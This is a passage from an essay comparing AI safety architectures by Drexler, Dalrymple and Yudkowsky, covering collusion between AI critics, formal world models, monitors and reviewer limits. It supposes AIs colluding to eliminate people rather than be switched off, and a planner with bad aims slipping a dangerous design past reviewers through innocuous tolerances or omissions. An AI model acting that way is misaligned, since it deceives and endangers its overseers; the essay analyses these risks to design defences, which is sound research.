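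Two AIs could also cooperate against people without sharing a goal. Even if they wanted to use the world in different ways, both might prefer getting rid of people and tossing a coin for control to letting people switch them both off. Another participant in the discussion replied that such alliances are temporary, because whichever AI becomes stronger will turn on the other. That could well be true, but it would happen too late to help anyone. The same participant made a better point, which was that an AI that partly shares human aims might side with people from the start.

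Drexler answered that he was claiming only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that examples of arrangements that fail do not refute this. To dismiss the whole approach, he thought, somebody would need something like a theorem. He suggested several precautions:

- use different systems for different roles, instead of copies of one
- restrict what they can send each other
- deny them a shared clock, so that they cannot coordinate the timing of their actions
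- run a system again from a saved state with different inputs, to see whether its behaviour changes

The first precaution matters a great deal. Suppose that each of ten critics has a 30% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 3%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 70%. Drexler accepts that people should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. The decisions of most current language models are probably neither fully independent nor identical, because developers train the models on much of the same text.

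Dalrymple finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs. For a contest between two AIs with no other constraints, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects collusion to become nearly certain as they grow more capable. His own architecture gives AIs less opportunity to collude. The AIs advise a checking program on where to search next, and bad advice can slow the program down but cannot make it accept a false proof.

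That protection covers only questions whose answers can be proved. No program can check whether a rival government will back down, so people would have to rely on the planner and its critics for the judgements where collusion is hardest to detect. Yudkowsky's preference for a single designer that never thinks about minds is most persuasive here, although it leaves people to make those judgements without an AI's help.

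### Whether the danger only moves

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to splitting AI into services on different grounds. He expected that either the separate systems would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. A commenter on Dalrymple's architecture compared proposals of this kind to a shell game, in which the part with large effects on the world is always under some other shell.

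Dalrymple says that the powerful general AI does the planning, and that the formal specification and the proof keep it on target. He offers this as a stopgap, and does not object to the charge that it avoids the central problem, if that problem is building an AI that humanity could defer to forever.

The commenter thought the central problem was the more modest one of building a system that gains a lot of understanding that people lack, and uses it for something impressive, without killing them. The AI would gain that understanding while building its world model, before there was any plan to check. Dalrymple replied that the world model would mostly organise science that people already have, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering.

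He is probably right about hardware that monitors AI chips, because people already understand the physics, but he may be wrong about molecular machines. If Yudkowsky is correct that they depend on concepts nobody has yet, a drafting system of roughly human ability might not find those concepts. Developers would then need a superhuman system to write the world model, and reviewers would have to learn a new science before they could approve the model.

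Drexler's arrangement deliberately moves the danger from the designer to the planner. The planner must be very good at predicting rivals, one of the abilities Yudkowsky most wanted to avoid building. The arrangement is defensible only if a planner is easier for people to monitor than a designer. A planner's proposals can be a few pages of ordinary language, whereas the blueprint for a molecular machine might specify a trillion atoms.

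### Writing and reviewing a model of politics

The world may be too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate pictures must be possible. Third, every plan for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit.

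The third reply is the strongest, and it also applies to the restricted designer, because people have to write down W in either case. The second reply shows only that an AI could have such a model, perhaps in a form no person could read.

They also show how uncertainty weakens a guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

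(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model of world politics has a 1% chance of going wrong each week, a proof that covers two years guarantees only about a 35% chance of success. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of success would require a weekly chance of error of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers might achieve that for a power supply, but it is hard to imagine achieving it for a model of how governments react to an unprecedented machine.

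Reviewers would also have trouble. Dalrymple concedes that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He hopes that the right concepts will make the world model surprisingly compact. He also points to Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code. But programmers can also find mistakes by running the code, and nobody can test a model of a war by fighting the war several times.

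Ammann recognises that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. The programme is funding tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare events with the model while a system is running. These would help with a power grid but might detect a problem too late with self-copying machines.

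Dalrymple thinks that if any of his main hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan will fail without doing harm. This is plausible if the proof is impossible, because nobody will deploy the system without it. It is less plausible if the proof succeeds only because everyone overlooked something a rival might do.

### Compared with a fully restricted designer

| | Restricted designer alone | Drexler's separate systems | Dalrymple's written world model |
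|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know | How owners, rivals and bystanders will behave, and how to express this in physical terms | Enough to judge the options and criticisms that AIs give them | Enough to approve the whole world model and safety specification |
| What the AI must know | Engineering | Planners, critics and attackers must understand people, but designers need not | Drafting systems must understand people, and the planner receives whatever the world model contains about them |
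| Where people would catch an error | While writing the specification, in prototypes, or after deployment | In criticism and simulated attacks, then in small trials | In review, in a failed proof, or when monitors find that events do not match the model |

People could also put a restricted designer inside Drexler's arrangement. The planner and the attacking team would have knowledge of people, but they would produce short documents that people could read. Nobody could read the designer's blueprint in full, so the designer would be given no knowledge of people it might deceive. This looks better than having one system with knowledge of people do both the planning and the design, and it gives the people who write the specification far more help than they would have alone.

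This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the attacking team's discoveries would add to the clues in the specification. Second, a planner with bad aims could use the designer without communicating with it directly. It could recommend harmless-looking tolerances that permit a dangerous machine, or fail to mention an attack it had thought of. Reviewers can miss such an omission even if they read every line of the specification.
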